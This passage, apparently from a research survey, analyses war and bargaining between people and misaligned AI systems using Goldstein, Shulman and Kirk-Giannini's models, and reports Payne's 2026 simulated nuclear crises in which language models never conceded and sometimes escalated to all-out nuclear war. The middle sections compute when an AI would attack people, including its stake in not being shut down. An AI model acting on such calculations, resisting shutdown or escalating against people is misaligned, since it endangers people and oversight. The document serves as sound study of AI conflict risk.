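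Goldstein expects the two sides to interpret the same evidence differently and to bluff, though he recognises that uncertainty could affect both equally and leave them in agreement. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also put their own chance of winning at 100 percent. But uncertainty could also protect people, as Fearon argued it protects nuclear states from a disarming strike.

Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may face a commitment problem. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep getting stronger, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power and perhaps as the systems improve themselves. People would then have a reason for preventive war.

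Suppose people and an AI system have resources of 100 to divide now and another 100 later. People have a 70 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 percent chance later. A war destroys a fifth of the resources in both periods, and whoever wins now keeps what is left in both, so fighting now is worth 112 to people. If they wait, the AI system can offer them at most the whole 100 now. Whatever it promises, it will later have to give them only the 8 they could expect from war, so waiting is worth at most 108 (own arithmetic).

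This danger is smaller if power shifts gradually, because the two sides can keep adjusting the bargain. The danger also depends on what they are bargaining over. An AI system that agrees to an off-switch is weaker in every later dispute, as are people who let the system improve itself. Goldstein thinks such compromises are unusually hard to reach.

Goldstein's last cause of war concerns how wars stay limited. Armies often spare each other's civilians or stop at a river without a formal agreement, because each side expects the other to respect the same obvious line. Following Schelling, Goldstein calls these lines focal points. An AI system may have no civilians for people to spare in return for their own, and its computers may be inside human cities. In his numerical example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the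 other gets 0.3. Each side therefore limits itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same (own arithmetic).

Without these focal points, a campaign of retaliation would be harder to end as well as to limit. If people offer to stop once the adversary leaves a port, they can see whether troops have withdrawn, but it is harder to check whether copies of an AI system remain in the port's computers. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy in retaliation. He also proposes trade, limits on how fast AI improves, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions.

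Goldstein's point about shifting power is the most worrying, because better information would not solve the problem. But the shift might lead people to attack an AI system rather than the reverse, because a system that expects to become stronger has a reason to wait unless it thinks people are about to strike.

### When an AI system would rather cooperate

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems that are indifferent to people and might defeat them but could not be confident of it. He argued that whether such a system attacks depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating, compared with what it would get from a successful or a failed attack. A system with a lower chance of winning is therefore less dangerous, because it is both less likely to succeed and less likely to try.

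Let *W* be what a successful attack is worth to the system, *L* what a failed one is worth, and *C* what cooperation is worth. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above

(*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

The table gives this threshold when success is worth 100 (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

| Worth of cooperation | Worth of a failed attack | Attacks if its chance of success is above |
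|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | −100 | 55% |
| 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 60 | −100 | 80% |

In this example, raising the value of cooperation from 10 to 60 deters the system slightly more than adding a punishment of 100. That value also depends on assurance that people won't shut the system down even if it cooperates. If the system thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they will, the value of cooperation falls from 60 to 12, and without a punishment the system attacks if its chance of success is above 12 percent (own arithmetic).

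Shulman suggested that if people could not make systems reliably safe, they should build ones whose demands they could satisfy with few resources. A system that only wanted one data centre to run undisturbed might get 95 out of a possible 100 by cooperating, and would then attack only if it was more than 95 percent sure of winning (this report's arithmetic). A system that wanted as many resources as possible would always gain much more from taking everything. Shulman also proposed that people make credible commitments to narrow the gap between what a system gets from cooperating and what it could get from a successful attack.

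Trade could make cooperation more valuable without anyone having to satisfy the system completely. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* describes one possible stable relationship between people and AI as mutualism, in which different groups or species benefit each other. This relationship would last only while people could provide something using fewer resources than the system would need to provide it for itself.

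### Past some gap in capability

Many people doubt that bargaining theory applies to AI at all. One reader of the online introduction to *Will AI and humanity go to war?* replied that "you can't negotiate with a hurricane" and pictured a disaster caused by AI the same way. The reader added that working out how ants might negotiate with people looks like a small part of the ants' problem.

The hurricane is a poor comparison because it has no aims, so it could not respond to a threat even from someone able to hurt it. The ants are a better comparison because people do have aims and respond to costs, but ants cannot impose costs large enough to change where people build. Goldstein accepts this limit and excludes systems dramatically stronger than people from his argument, because the costs of a conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence might be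 as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice, and that it could also become far more numerous by copying itself.

In the bargaining example, suppose the system has a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 percent of the resources. People could expect war to leave them with about 1 percent of the resources on average, and the system would prefer war to any bargain that gave them more than about 2 percent. Threats to punish a failed attack also deter such a system less. If success is worth 100 and cooperation 10, a system that is 99.9 percent sure of winning would hold back only if failure meant a loss of more than about 90,000 (own arithmetic).

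The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. This seems most likely when both sides are powerful. If only the AI system is powerful, people may be unable to do it much damage.

A weaker side might survive by being hard to understand. In a talk that Self-Aware Systems (2009) summarised, Omohundro imagined beings that could redesign their own bodies. In a conflict, each makes itself so complex that its rivals waste resources trying to work out what it is doing. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction". Setting a problem can be much easier than solving it. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but might need years to recover them from the product. Omohundro thought this difference would let some weaker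 beings coexist with stronger ones, if a widely held but unproven conjecture in computer science is true.

That may help people hide messages or weapons, much as decoys can protect missiles. It does less to protect the people themselves, because they can't redesign their bodies and an attacker doesn't need to understand a city to destroy it.

The opposing view is probably right that past some point people would have nothing left to threaten, but that point depends on how much the system relies on people as well as on how intelligent it is. A brilliant system that still depended on human engineers for electricity would have a lot to lose from a war, while a less brilliant one with its own power plants, factories and robots might have very little to lose.

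### Conflict between AI systems

People might also face several AI systems that threaten one another. In a draft paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one system or several would shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. They think several would probably be safer for people. If each system had a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant system would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large group would. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do, though they could die in a war between the systems.

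Their model compares three times. Attack time is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival. Defence time is how long it needs to prepare a defence that would stop such an attack. Lag is how far the second system, the laggard, is behind the first, the leader. If both systems need the same attack and defence times, the leader's attack succeeds when

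attack time < lag + defence time

A lag gives the leader a head start, so a defence that takes no longer to prepare than the attack may still come too late. The laggard's own attack succeeds against a leader that is preparing a defence when

lag + attack time < defence time

Suppose an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 60, and the leader can start planning on day 0 and the laggard on day 30. If the leader chooses to defend itself, its defence is ready on day 60, too late to stop the laggard's attack on day 50. With a lag of 45 days, the laggard would attack on day 65 and fail. If the leader had chosen to attack instead, it would have disabled the laggard on day 20, before the laggard had started planning (own arithmetic). The laggard can therefore succeed only when attacks are much quicker to prepare than defences and the leader has not attacked first.

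In this model, a successful attack leaves nobody able to retaliate, so only the prospect of failure can deter an attack. In one of the paper's examples, the lag lasts months while attacks and defences take days, and the leader puts its chance of victory at 92 percent or more. If the leader values victory at 100 and peace at 50, and estimates its chance of victory at 92 percent, it holds back only if it values failure at −525 or lower (own arithmetic). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that if failure is no worse for the leader than peace, it will attack on any chance of success.

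Doubt about who is ahead makes attacks less attractive. A system that may be behind has to worry that a rival will attack before it can, so it has more reason to build a defence. Having more rivals also makes attacks less attractive, because the attacker would have to defeat them all. In the model, people are safer if no system can be sure it is ahead.

Unlike the laggard, people can begin preparing before a dangerous system exists. With the same times, people who started 50 days before the system could begin planning would be ready on day 10, before its attack on day 20 (own arithmetic). But it is difficult to know what to prepare for.

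### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can already use games to observe how AI systems respond to threats. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on crisis games between three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in a setting loosely based on the Cold War. One state had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces.

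On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and privately chose an action. They chose at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

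Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts and threats to the use of weapons, after which he could observe the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them, and after only 18 percent of those at least as severe as using a tactical nuclear weapon. The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would act.

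No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated severe nuclear actions by GPT-5.2. Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn to escalate than to give in, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

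He also concludes that conflict came faster when both sides had high credibility. The games between copies of the same model support this only weakly. Two copies of Claude with high credibility used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game in seven, but two copies of GPT-5.2, also with high credibility, played for all 40 turns.

The games can show that these models do not automatically become cautious when a rival threatens them with nuclear weapons. They can also reveal differences between settings that a single test would miss. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, but with a deadline it won six of eight and was far more willing to use nuclear weapons. Payne warns that a model that looks restrained in one setting may therefore be dangerous in another.

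These games are much weaker evidence of how an AI system would respond to a threat against itself. The models played human leaders with countries to defend, and losing had no consequences for the models themselves. In some scenarios, they were told that an opportunity might not come again, which encouraged them to act. The two states were also near equals, so no game tested whether a weak side could deter a far stronger one. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers carefully compare them with how people are known to reason.

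The 25 percent figure covers only responses after a crisis had become nuclear, so it isn't a general success rate for deterrence either, and it is open to the selection effect that Fearon described. The 268 actions come from only 21 games, so they are not independent tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, which might respond differently.
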